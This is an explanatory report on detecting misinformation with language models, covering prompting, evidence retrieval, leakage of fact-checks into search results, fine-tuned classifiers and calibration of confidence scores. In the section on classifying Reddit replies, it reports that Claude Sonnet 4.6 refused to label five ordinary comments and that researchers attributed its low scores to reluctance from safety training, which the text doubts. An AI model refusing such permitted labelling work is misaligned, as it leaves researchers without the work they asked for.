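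Chen and Shu also had ChatGPT write a new article from only the opening sentences of each false item. GPT-4, answering directly, then identified just 22.0% of the new political articles as misinformation. That drop is harder to interpret because the new articles contain material that the originals did not.

The experiment used only zero-shot prompts, so it doesn't show what models can do with a few examples. It also scored only false items, so a detector that called everything "nonfactual" would have scored 100%. The large gains from reasoning in the table might partly reflect a greater tendency to label any item "nonfactual". This problem affects the comparison between original and rewritten versions less, since the detector and its prompt stayed the same. The percentages are for GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

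### Checking a claim against evidence

A system can also look up evidence instead of judging a post by its text alone. A fact-checking pipeline usually begins by extracting the post's claims. The Port Ellery post claims that the plant stopped adding chlorine on Monday and that the council is concealing it. The system can set aside "Boil everything" because it is advice.

Next, the system turns each claim into search queries, selects passages from the results, and compares each passage with the claim. A notice from the water company reporting normal chlorine levels on Tuesday would count against the first claim, but a similar notice from March would be irrelevant. Finally, the model gives a verdict on each claim, and "insufficient evidence" should be one of the options. The model might well reject the first claim and find insufficient evidence on the second, so the designer has to decide how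 to label the whole post.

According to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), most systems assume access to a trusted source, such as Wikipedia or search engine results, and in practice judge a claim true if it agrees with what they find there. Errors in the source can therefore make the verdict wrong. If the water company's notice is false, a model will misclassify the post even if it compares the two perfectly.

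*Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection* (Li, Zhang and Malthouse, 2024) describes FactAgent, an early system of this kind built on GPT-3.5. It runs a fixed series of checks on a news item, covering sensational phrasing, spelling and grammar, common sense, political slant, the reputation of the web address, and conflicting reports found by search. The model then compares its findings with a checklist and must answer "real" or "fake". The team tested the whole series and some of its parts on 100 articles from each of three datasets. The table shows the F1 scores.

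| Method | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Sensational phrasing only | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Search only | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| All checks | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Search beat the plain prompt on all three datasets, but checking the headline for sensational phrasing did even better on two of them. Those results reflect how false headlines in the two datasets are worded as much as the value of evidence. The full system did best, but on PolitiFact and GossipCop it also had each article's web address and date, while the plain prompt had only the title. Each dataset had only 100 articles, so differences of a few points mean little.

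A much newer experiment, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), varied only the evidence. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with no evidence, with passages retrieved by a simple keyword method, and with "gold" passages already known to be the right ones. The claims came from two benchmarks, ClimateCheck and AVeriTeC. AVeriTeC consists of real claims that fact-checkers have examined.

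| Evidence in the prompt | Accuracy on AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Accuracy on ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Gold passages | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the model did far worse with poor evidence than with none. It got 51 claims right without evidence and only 24 right with the keyword results. Passages that merely shared words with a claim seem to have made the model miss claims it could otherwise get right. The study concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck, which is clearly correct for this pipeline.

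The gold passages, however, added only four correct answers on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck. A strong model may already answer many of the questions correctly without them, perhaps because its training data included fact-checks.

Search appears much more valuable in tests on more recent claims. In *CommunityFact*, every model without web access scored below the weakest model that had it, regardless of size or whether it used reasoning. Search probably helped more here than in the AVeriTeC result because models know less about recent claims and because the search tools built into commercial models are much better than keyword matching. Giving the models the web addresses cited in helpful Community Notes (corrections that X users attach to posts) improved results for some combinations of topic and language and worsened them for others.

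*VeriTaS* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several others on claims from the first quarter of 2026, with and without search. Llama 4 Maverick remained the weakest of the language models even with search. Almost all the models did worst on claims made in videos. Many also leaned strongly towards the verdict "Compromised", which would lead them to flag sound claims.

The quality of the sources may matter more than whether a model can search. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on thousands of political claims, using the models' own knowledge, web search, or evidence selected in advance. It concludes that models need the selected evidence to be reliable, even when they can reason and search. A platform with a fact-checking team can maintain a collection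 of such evidence. This helps less with breaking news, for which nobody has collected evidence yet.

### When the search finds the fact-check itself

Most benchmark claims come from fact-checks published on the web, so a model with a search tool can find the article that supplied the correct label and copy its verdict. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o with web search scored 74.6% on AVeriTeC partly in this way, because its search could not be restricted by date and often returned the fact-checks themselves. The paper's own system discarded everything published after the claim and still scored higher, at 76.4%, using an open model with only four billion parameters.

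Fact-checks are hard to block completely from search results. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known US fact-checking sites from its searches, along with any result that mentioned words such as "fact-check" or "debunk". That left 667 claims with no evidence. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out that verdicts still get through such filters, because several organisations may check the same claim and other outlets repeat their findings.

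Such filters also discard legitimate evidence. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) flagged leaks by web address and wording, and found that its method wrongly caught articles complaining about "fake news" in general and fact-checks of similar claims. For example, it treated a page about HIV-infected oranges from Libya as leaked evidence for a claim about HIV-infected chocolate eggs.

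A date limit is cleaner, because it restricts the evidence to what a checker could have known when the claim appeared. But if the Port Ellery water company published its test results two days after the post, a strict limit would exclude the best evidence. The limit also cannot remove verdicts that the model learned in training.

Li and colleagues restricted their searches by publication date on PolitiFact and GossipCop, but could not do so for the Snopes items because they had only titles. Search gave its largest improvement over the plain prompt on Snopes, from 0.61 to 0.72. Snopes is itself a fact-checking site, so some of that gain may have come from finding its own verdicts.

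Finding an existing fact-check is useful in practice because false claims recur, and a system that recognises an old one can link to the verdict. But a score obtained this way does not reliably predict performance on claims that nobody has checked. A developer who needs both abilities should report one score for claims that already have a published verdict and another for claims that do not.

### Which cues models rely on

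A model can label one post correctly for reasons that would give the wrong label on another. One way to check is to ask the model for its reasons, as Tai and colleagues did for content that US state legislators shared on Facebook in 2020 and 2021, all of it from websites with poor records for accuracy. Human coders judged 65% of the sample to be misleading or otherwise low in credibility. GPT-4o matched their judgments fairly well, with a macro-F1 of 0.82 across several prompts, but its score fell to 0.57 when it rated summaries instead of the full content.

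The researchers then read all of GPT-4o's explanations and sorted the reasons. The amount of detail or evidence came up 315 times, the quality of references 176 times, biased language 170 times and the reputation of the source 99 times. Misleading framing came up only 24 times, but GPT-4o was right in all of those cases. GPT-4o also tended to rate content highly for containing direct quotations, which is questionable when the quotations come from politicians, who may be the source of the false claim.

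Tai and colleagues conclude that the model relies on surface features rather than an understanding of what is true. Their largest category makes this conclusion somewhat less clear, because it also includes cases where GPT-4o considered whether a claim matched known events or had already been debunked. The model's stated reasons also may not describe how it arrived at its ratings.

Changing the input is a more direct test. Loru and colleagues gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that employs people to assess news sites. They instructed the models to judge "solely on the contents of the webpage", and Gemini 1.5 Flash achieved an F1 of 0.85. When they supplied only the web address, Gemini still scored 0.78, and GPT-4o mini fell only from 0.79 to 0.77.

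Most of the performance was therefore available from the outlet's name and whatever the models had already learned about it.

All three models also wrongly called reliable right-leaning outlets "unreliable" more often than reliable outlets of the centre or left. "Trump" and "deep state" were among the words on a page that the models most often listed as deciding an "unreliable" rating. A site that reports carefully on people who believe in a deep state would use those words too. The models were mid-sized or older even in 2025, so developers should repeat the test on the model they use, which takes little more than a list of rated outlets.

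Tone and form lead models to accept false claims and reject true ones. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, models accepted a story about McDonald's earnings that had invented figures and was written in the style of Reuters, but rejected a report that projected a fall of nearly 30% in Tesla's earnings. Some models treated events from after their training data ended as false because the events were unfamiliar. On WhaVax, 17 of 20 classifiers flagged a message that the medical experts had accepted, which urged friends to watch a report featuring two scientists. Sixteen missed a short message that the experts had labelled misinformation, which insinuated that "some vaccine" might have gone wrong.

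Search tools reduce these problems only if the model uses them. Loru and colleagues also built a version of their test in which Gemini and GPT could read further pages and search the web before rating an outlet. The researchers instructed both models not to use prior knowledge, and to check after each step whether another page or search would improve the assessment. Gemini searched the web for 23% of the 71 outlets, and GPT for 20%.

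## Fine-tuning a classifier, and when it beats prompting

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its labels match those on a set of training posts. A prompt usually holds a handful of examples, but a training set can hold thousands, so the model can learn a labelling standard that nobody has put into words. It can also learn patterns that come only from how people collected the posts. Fine-tuned classifiers often outscore prompted ones, sometimes because they learned the standard and sometimes because they learned these patterns.

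### From a post to a loss

An encoder such as BERT first splits a post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each token's vector using the others. The result is one vector for the whole post, with 768 numbers in the base version of BERT.

A small final layer, the classification head, turns that vector into a label. *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (Patel, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) gives its calculation as z = w·h + b, where h is the vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The head multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The sigmoid function, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a probability that the post is misinformation. The classifier flags the post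 if p reaches a threshold, typically 0.5. With more than two labels, the head calculates a score for each, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose experts have checked the invented post about Port Ellery's water plant and labelled it misinformation. To keep the arithmetic short, let the encoder produce only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5). With w = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and b = 0, z = 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.2 and p ≈ 0.55, so the classifier only just flags the post.

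Cross-entropy loss measures how far that probability, p, is from the label, y, which is 1 for misinformation and 0 for acceptable. The loss is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Here y is 1, so the loss is −ln 0.55, or 0.60. It would be 0.01 if p were 0.99 and 4.6 if p were 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The slope of the loss for each weight is (p − y) times the matching number in h, and p − y is −0.45. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, each weight moves by 0.045 times its number in h. The new values are w = (0.39, 0.455, 0.2225) and b = 0.045. For the same post, z is now 0.48, p is 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. The chain rule gives the slopes for the encoder's own weights, so training can change the vectors as well as the head.

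This calculation doesn't use any facts about the water in Port Ellery. If the experts had wrongly labelled the post acceptable, the same calculation would have lowered p. The classifier therefore learns shortcuts as readily as signs of falsehood.

Real training uses much smaller steps and several posts at a time. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DistilBERT on batches of eight Reddit comments with a learning rate of 0.00002. They stopped when two passes through the data brought no improvement on comments held back for checking. Patel and colleagues first froze the encoder and trained only the head, then gradually unfroze the encoder's layers, using smaller steps for the layers nearest the input. This is meant to preserve what the encoder learned about language in its original training.

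### Adapters for larger models

A generative model can become a classifier in much the same way. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) prompts a model such as LLaMA to say whether an article is fake or real, and uses the scores the model gives to those two words as its next word. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so scores of 2 for "fake" and 1 for "real" become 73% and 27%. Training then uses cross-entropy loss as before.

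Fine-tuning a large model is difficult because it takes so much memory. Training has to store the model's billions of weights, plus running averages for every weight it adjusts. *LoRA* (2021) proposes low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The tuned model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W.

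*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning, using a third of the graphics memory, with quality at least as good. Developers can add BA into W after training, so the tuned model runs at the same speed as the original. It isn't faster because every post still passes through the whole large model.

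Training an adapter can also change how a model acts, for instance by making it refuse requests based on false notices, but a classifier only has to output a label.

### What Grover detected

Grover, one of the first language models fine-tuned to detect fake news, classified articles by whether a person or a model wrote them, not by whether they were true. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, first trained it on 120 gigabytes of news to write an article that matched a given headline, date and publisher. They then turned a version of the same model into a classifier by adding a head that took the vector at the end of an article as input, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 articles, half written by people and half by Grover.

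The two labels were "human" and "machine", so a false story written by a person would count as "human" and an accurate company report written by a program would count as "machine". The researchers were preparing for a future in which propagandists used generators, where authorship might be a useful warning sign. Authorship is a much weaker sign now that people use language models for all kinds of honest writing.

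Grover identified its own articles with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best other detector. Much of that lead came from size, since that version of Grover had 1.5 billion parameters and the other detectors had at most 355 million. Among models with about 350 million parameters, tested on articles from the largest generator, Grover scored 79.5%, GPT-2 70.1% and BERT 68.0%.

Zellers and colleagues also investigated which features the detector relied on. To keep its text coherent, a generator usually chooses only among the more probable next words, for instance those that together hold 96% of the probability. People sometimes choose a word outside that group. If each of a person's words has a 96% chance of falling inside it, the chance that 100 words in a row all do is 0.96^100, or less than 2%, whereas the generator's words always do. A detector that estimates these probabilities well can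 identify generated text by its lack of unlikely words, which may be why Grover was best at detecting its own output. Zellers and colleagues write that their detectors "primarily leverage distributional features rather than evidence".

### BERT against GPT-3.5

Once chatbots became widely available, researchers could ask whether fine-tuning was still necessary. *Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) compared a fine-tuned BERT with GPT-3.5 on Chinese news posts from Weibo21 and English celebrity news from GossipCop. The researchers removed duplicates and split both datasets by date. BERT was trained on 5,204 Chinese items and 3,884 English ones, while the few-shot prompts for GPT-3.5 contained four examples. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

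| Method | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot with reasoning | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples with reasoning | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.753 | 0.765 |

BERT outperformed the best prompt on both datasets, even though it was given at most 170 tokens of each item. The margin was clear in English but only 0.028 in Chinese.

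The team then read the reasons GPT-3.5 gave for 500 items from each dataset. Most concerned the writing or common sense. For example, GPT-3.5 described a warning about maggots in cherries as "extremely urgent" in tone. In 17% of the Chinese items and 24% of the English ones, it tried to check the facts from memory, and its macro-F1 on those items was lower, at about 0.63. In one case it accepted a false report that 18-year-olds in China could now marry. Its stated reason was that Chinese law already allowed this.

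Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 produced useful reasons but combined them badly. Their best evidence is that GPT-3.5 scored higher on the English data when prompted to use only common-sense reasons (0.698) than when it reasoned freely (0.666). A model that weighed its reasons well should not do better with fewer of them. On the Chinese data, however, the two scores were almost equal.

The team also combined BERT with two GPT-3.5 prompts, one about writing and one about common sense. A majority vote scored 0.735 in Chinese and 0.724 in English, worse than BERT alone. An "oracle" score, which counts an item as correct if any of the three was right, reached 0.908 and 0.878. These oracle scores are weaker evidence of room for improvement than they appear, because with two possible labels, three independent coin tosses would include a right answer 87.5% of the time.

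### How the hybrid network uses the reasons

These results led the team to build a network in which BERT classifies news items with the help of analyses written by GPT-3.5. For each item, GPT-3.5 writes one analysis of the writing and one based on common sense. The team left out factual analyses because GPT-3.5 was unreliable on facts. One BERT model encodes the item and another encodes the analyses.

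The network then compares the item with each analysis through cross-attention, a calculation that lets every token in one text draw on the most relevant tokens in the other. It uses the results to make an extra prediction of which verdict GPT-3.5 reached in each analysis, so that it learns to interpret the analysis. It also predicts whether that verdict was correct, which the team treats as a measure of how useful the analysis is. Finally, the network weights each analysis's vector, adds the weighted vectors to the item's vector, and passes the sum to a head that produces the label.

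All these parts train together. The total loss is the cross-entropy for the final label, plus β1 times the losses for usefulness and β2 times the losses for GPT-3.5's verdicts, where β1 and β2 are weights the researchers choose. The network can thus use thousands of labelled items to learn when a certain kind of reason is worth following, whereas GPT-3.5 had to decide this with four examples or none.

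The network reached a macro-F1 of 0.784 in Chinese and 0.790 in English, the highest scores in the study. Simply joining the analyses' vectors to BERT's gave 0.767 and 0.777, so nearly half of the gain over BERT came from adding the analyses. The network's scores support the claim that the reasons are useful better than the oracle score does, because the network selected among the reasons without being given the correct answer.

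Calling GPT-3.5 for every item is expensive, so the team also trained a version that sees only the news item and learns to reproduce the network's combined vector. It scored 0.771 and 0.778. Using this cheaper version by default and sending 23% of the items, selected by its confidence, to the full network matched the full network's 0.784.

The gap between BERT and GPT-3.5 may not hold for other models or datasets. Chen and colleagues tested several models of similar age and reported that prompting could match fine-tuning on two of three text datasets. On one, a set of English headlines from fact-checking sites, the best prompted model had a macro-F1 of 62%, compared with 56% for BERT. On the other, FakeNewsNet, prompting matched fine-tuning only in accuracy. The prompted model with the highest accuracy, 84%, had a macro-F1 of 50%, compared with 71% for BERT. Fine-tuning did clearly better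 on the third dataset, a set of Chinese rumours.

Newer models have done better. When dos Santos and colleagues tested models on WhatsApp messages about vaccines, GPT-5.1 given eight examples was statistically level with the best classical classifier. This was a logistic regression trained on vectors from a Qwen model, in effect a classification head on a frozen encoder.

### Classifying replies to false claims

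The June 2026 study by Lee and colleagues favours fine-tuning more strongly. It labels 900 Reddit comments as belief, fact-check or other, according to how they respond to claims that PolitiFact had already rated. A classifier with a perfect score on this task could help show how a false claim spreads, but it could not determine whether a new claim was true.

The researchers trained RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four fifths of the comments, or 240 per topic, and tested them on the rest, rotating until every comment had been in the test set once. The prompted models saw no examples and chose among three labels: "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". The table shows F1 scores for the fine-tuned models and four of the seven prompted models.

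| Model | Belief | Fact-check | Other | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The prompted models did worst on belief, which the researchers consider the most serious class to miss. They think this happened because people who correct a claim tend to cite a source or contradict it openly, while people who believe it often express this through anger or sarcasm. Sonnet, the most capable of the three commercial models, had the lowest belief score. It also refused to label five of the 900 comments, which the researchers then gave to an older version of Sonnet.

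The researchers attribute Sonnet's result to safety training, which they think makes it reluctant to say that a comment "spreads misinformation". Five refusals are far too few to explain the score. A more general reluctance might explain it, but the researchers did not test for one.

The wording of the labels seems a more likely cause. For the claim that one couple owns almost all of California's water, the annotators' description of belief includes outrage, anti-billionaire sentiment and calls to action. For the claim that Donald Trump told people to drink or inject bleach, it includes ridicule and political humour. Under those descriptions, a comment such as "Tax every last billionaire" could count as belief, though it makes no claim about water. If a model is given only the phrase "spreads misinformation", not applying it to that comment is reasonable, but RoBERTa had hundreds of examples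 of how the annotators used the label.

The study's second test supports this reading. It replaced the generic labels with more specific ones for each topic, such as "outrage" and "endorse", and mapped the answers back to the three classes. Sonnet's macro-F1 rose to 0.65 on water, 0.52 on bleach and 0.54 on the third claim, about a deported man's tattoos, compared with 0.69, 0.62 and 0.56 for RoBERTa. The study emphasises RoBERTa's advantage on belief, but with the new labels Sonnet's belief scores averaged 0.55, slightly above RoBERTa's 0.52 for all comments together.

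The new labels did not help every model. Haiku's macro-F1 on the bleach claim fell from 0.48 to 0.40. The researchers also wrote the labels after studying the annotated comments, so Sonnet's prompts benefited from the test set, yet RoBERTa still led Sonnet by about 0.05 on average. The study did not test the prompted models with the annotators' full descriptions and some labelled examples, which would be the obvious next comparison.

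### Near-perfect scores on financial news

The gap was much larger in a 2026 competition that used Jiang and colleagues' genuine and altered financial paragraphs. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) describes the winning entry, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with low-rank adapters.

Six models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters scored 49% to 56% before fine-tuning and 86% to 97% afterwards. The largest model scored highest, but the smallest reached 96% with no examples in its prompt. On the competition's private test set, the winning system scored 96.3%, while GPT-4.1 prompted with two examples scored 57.0%.

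It is hard to see how a model could do this by judging truth. One pair of paragraphs is identical except that Hilton's shares have risen 11.2% since the last earnings report in the genuine version and 0.6% in the altered one. Hoang and Nguyen call such cases "fundamentally intractable" for anyone who has not seen the original, but they suggest that fine-tuning taught the models to recognize subtle signs of manipulation, such as faulty causal reasoning. That could apply to the paragraphs in which GPT-4.1 changed the cause of an event, but not to the Hilton pair.

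One likely explanation is that the models had seen the other half of many pairs. Hoang and Nguyen randomly assigned 70% of the development data to training. If they split individual paragraphs, a model could learn the genuine Hilton paragraph in training and then reject a near-copy with a different number. Their error analysis supports this explanation. The misclassified paragraphs shared "the complete absence of positive ('True') samples in the training set", and the fine-tuned model's misses were concentrated on stories it had not seen in either version.

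Training on the other half of a pair may not explain the whole score. With such a split, about 70% of test paragraphs would have their partner in the training set. A model that classified all of those correctly and guessed the rest would score about 85%, unless the same genuine text appeared in several pairs.

Traces of GPT-4.1's writing could account for the rest. The model wrote every altered paragraph, while the genuine ones came from a news site, so a classifier could do well by recognising GPT-4.1's phrasing or punctuation. It would then be detecting machine-written text, as Grover did, even though the labels were "true" and "false". Jiang and colleagues checked whether simple surface features revealed the answer, but only for the task in which a model sees both versions, so their check cannot rule out traces in single paragraphs.

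The small model's success also fits this explanation. With half a billion parameters, it is very unlikely to know more about company earnings than GPT-5.2, which did no better than guessing on these paragraphs without fine-tuning. But the small model could easily learn to recognise a style or a repeated paragraph.

The organisers could improve the test by keeping both versions of each story together, in either the training set or the test set, and by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the genuine paragraphs too, without changing their meaning. If accuracy stayed near 96%, the models would have learned more than the patterns of this dataset. Until someone runs that test, the result is good evidence that fine-tuning can learn this dataset, but almost no evidence that it can detect a false number in new articles.

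### Labels, cost, speed and new topics

The choice between the two methods depends first on how many labels a team has. Lee and colleagues' RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a few hundred labelled comments per topic, beat the zero-shot models. Two annotators could produce that many labels in a few weeks at most. A team with only a dozen labelled posts has little choice but to prompt. Prompting removes the need for training labels, but the team still needs labelled posts to test its prompt. If the definition of misinformation changes, both methods need new test labels, and the fine-tuned model also needs retraining.

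Fine-tuned encoders have a large advantage in running costs. Lee and colleagues measured the following.

| Model | Seconds per comment | API charge per 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.004 | None |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.007 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.20 | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.48 | $1.32 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 11.82 | $0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.96 | $3.11 |

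The charges cover labelling each comment under both sets of labels, including retries, so a single pass would cost roughly half as much. The times for the commercial models include network delays, so they are not directly comparable with the others. RoBERTa takes 0.007 seconds per comment, so it could label a million comments in about two hours on one graphics processor. Labelling the same comments once with Haiku would cost more than $600 at the study's rate. That is a small sum for a research project but not for a platform that has to classify millions of posts every day.

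Training a classifier costs little, usually much less than paying people to label the posts. Patel and colleagues report that DistilBERT needed about 20 minutes for three passes through their data, and that it matched RoBERTa's F1 of 0.88 with about half as many parameters.

The main risk of fine-tuning is that the classifier will do worse on new topics, and a larger model can make this worse. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) trained classifiers on the ISOT news articles after removing duplicates and the Reuters name. On a random split, DistilBERT reached an F1 of 0.9993 and a simple word-count classifier reached 0.9905. Verma then trained both on some of the dataset's subject sections and tested them on others. DistilBERT lost 12.9 points of average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, while the simple classifier lost 5.2.

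With the share of fake articles held constant, DistilBERT's F1 on the new sections was 0.689, compared with 0.943 for the simple classifier. DistilBERT had scored 0.9995 on the articles held back for checking during training. Verma concludes that DistilBERT, the more powerful model, was better at exploiting differences in publishers' styles. ISOT is an extreme case, so most classifiers should lose less. But other classifiers can have the same problem, and a team that checks its classifier only on familiar topics cannot detect it in advance.

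A prompted model has not learned the quirks of a particular training set, but it can still be sensitive to how a story is presented. *MANTIS* (2026) tested four zero-shot models on 1,350 items from Weibo21 and on versions that presented the same news differently. Every model had a substantially lower macro-F1 on at least one set of altered versions. The models also did better on military news than on education or disasters.

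A platform therefore can't assume that either method will score the same on a new topic. It could have experts label a few hundred posts on the topic, test its fine-tuned classifier and a prompted model on them, and use whichever does better while it collects enough labels to retrain the classifier.

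## Measuring a detector before it is used

Testing two detectors on a few hundred labelled posts can show which one sorts those posts better. How many of its flags will be right on a real feed also depends on how much misinformation the feed contains, so the test alone doesn't show that.

### When misinformation is rare

Suppose a platform runs a detector on one million posts, 1% of which are false. The detector flags 90% of the false posts (its recall) and clears 90% of the true ones (its specificity).

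| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| True posts | 99,000 | 891,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 108,000 | 892,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 ÷ 108,000, or 8.3%, so eleven of every twelve flags are on true posts. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false posts, the same detector would have 90% precision.

If the base rate b is the share of posts that are misinformation, precision is recall × b ÷ [recall × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]. With recall and specificity still at 90%, precision is 50% when 10% of posts are misinformation and 0.9% when 0.1% are.

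Better recall would barely raise precision. A detector that caught all 10,000 false posts but also flagged 99,000 true ones would have a precision of 9.2%. For half the flags to be right at 90% recall, the detector could flag at most 9,000 true posts, which requires a specificity of 99.1%. A test set with 200 true posts is too small to confirm that, because one wrong flag gives a specificity of 99.5% and two give 99.0%. On the real feed, that one extra mistake corresponds to nearly 5,000 more wrong flags.

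### Two strong classifiers on the same posts

The Reddit cancer study shows that two detectors with similar test scores can behave differently outside the test set. Pessianzadeh and colleagues tried 21 models and chose GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash. On 390 labelled posts, both had a recall of 98.1%, with specificities of 82.9% and 83.3%. The team then ran both on the other 133,813 posts. The test-set counts below are calculated from the published rates.

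| | Test set (390 posts) | Remaining posts (133,813) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flags | 193 | 2,933 |
| Gemini's flags | 192 | 3,680 |
| Posts that both flagged | 189 | 1,730 |
| Posts that at least one flagged | 196 | 4,883 |
| Overlap | 96% | 35% |

The two models still gave the same label to 97.6% of the remaining posts, but only because both passed nearly all of them. They agreed on about a third of the posts that at least one of them flagged.

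At least one of the test results must therefore not hold for the collection. If both models caught 98.1% of the misinformation in the collection, each would have missed fewer than 60 posts. Almost every post that only one model flagged would be a false alarm, and at most 61% of GPT-4o's flags and 49% of Gemini's would be correct, compared with about 80% on the test set. If precision is higher than these limits, recall must be lower than 98.1% for at least one of the models. We cannot tell from the study which test results fail to hold, because the experts labelled only the test set.

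The specificity measured on the test set is also misleading, but it is too low. A specificity of 83% would mean about 23,000 false alarms in the collection, nearly eight times the total number of flags GPT-4o produced, so its real specificity there must be about 98% or higher. The test set was unusually difficult on this measure because it included dozens of harmless posts that the screening models had wrongly flagged. The base-rate formula gives accurate results only if its rates are measured on posts like the ones in the feed.

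For their analysis of cancer misinformation, Pessianzadeh and colleagues kept only the 1,730 posts that both models flagged, and they warn against treating that number as the true amount of misinformation. Requiring both models to agree is a sensible way to get a cleaner sample. But models can make the same mistakes, as the screening models did, so agreement does not replace expert labels.

Experts could instead label random samples of the posts flagged by both models, by only one and by neither. The last group is the hardest to measure. Suppose they read 1,000 of its 128,930 posts and found misinformation in two. The best estimate would be 258 missed posts, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30 to more than 900. Any recall figure for a real feed has this kind of uncertainty, which a small enriched test set does not reveal.

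### Whether confidence scores match accuracy

Detectors often give a confidence score with each label, and a platform might send only the labels with low confidence to a person for review. This works best if the scores are calibrated, meaning that labels with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The table below sorts 1,000 labels from a hypothetical detector by confidence.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Correct labels | Accuracy |
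|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 80% | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% |

This detector is overconfident at every level. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each row weighted by its share of the labels. The detector's ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all the labels, where the outcome is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The detector's Brier score is 0.216, and lower is better for both measures.

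Neither ECE nor the Brier score is enough alone. The detector is right 70.5% of the time, so if it gave every label a confidence of 70.5%, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.208, but the scores would not help anyone choose which labels to check. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) shows this problem because it measures the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The detector in the table has an AUC of 0.63, and constant confidence would give 0.5, the same as guessing. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which scores true and false statements in eight languages, reports all three measures.

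Current models' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness and formality, and state how likely each rating was to be close to the human one. GPT-5-mini's rankings of the texts were the closest to people's, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.466. None of the tasks was misinformation detection, but they are similar in form, since a model judges a text and researchers compare its judgement with a human label.

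Keeping only high-confidence labels can make an analysis worse. In one test, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to label sentences from Federal Reserve minutes and estimated how the committee's stance varied with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all the model's labels and 0.026 with only those above 90% confidence.

Developers can adjust confidence scores using labelled examples. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to accuracy, often cut ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03. Wang and colleagues warn that it also tends to push all the scores towards the overall accuracy, much like the constant 70.5% above. They prefer temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, but their Brier scores do not support that preference. For the stated confidence of one small DeepSeek model, the Brier score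 was better after Platt scaling (0.157) than after temperature scaling (0.250). However, *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that temperature scaling considerably improved the calibration of a fact-checking model. Developers can try both methods and compare all three measures on fresh labels.

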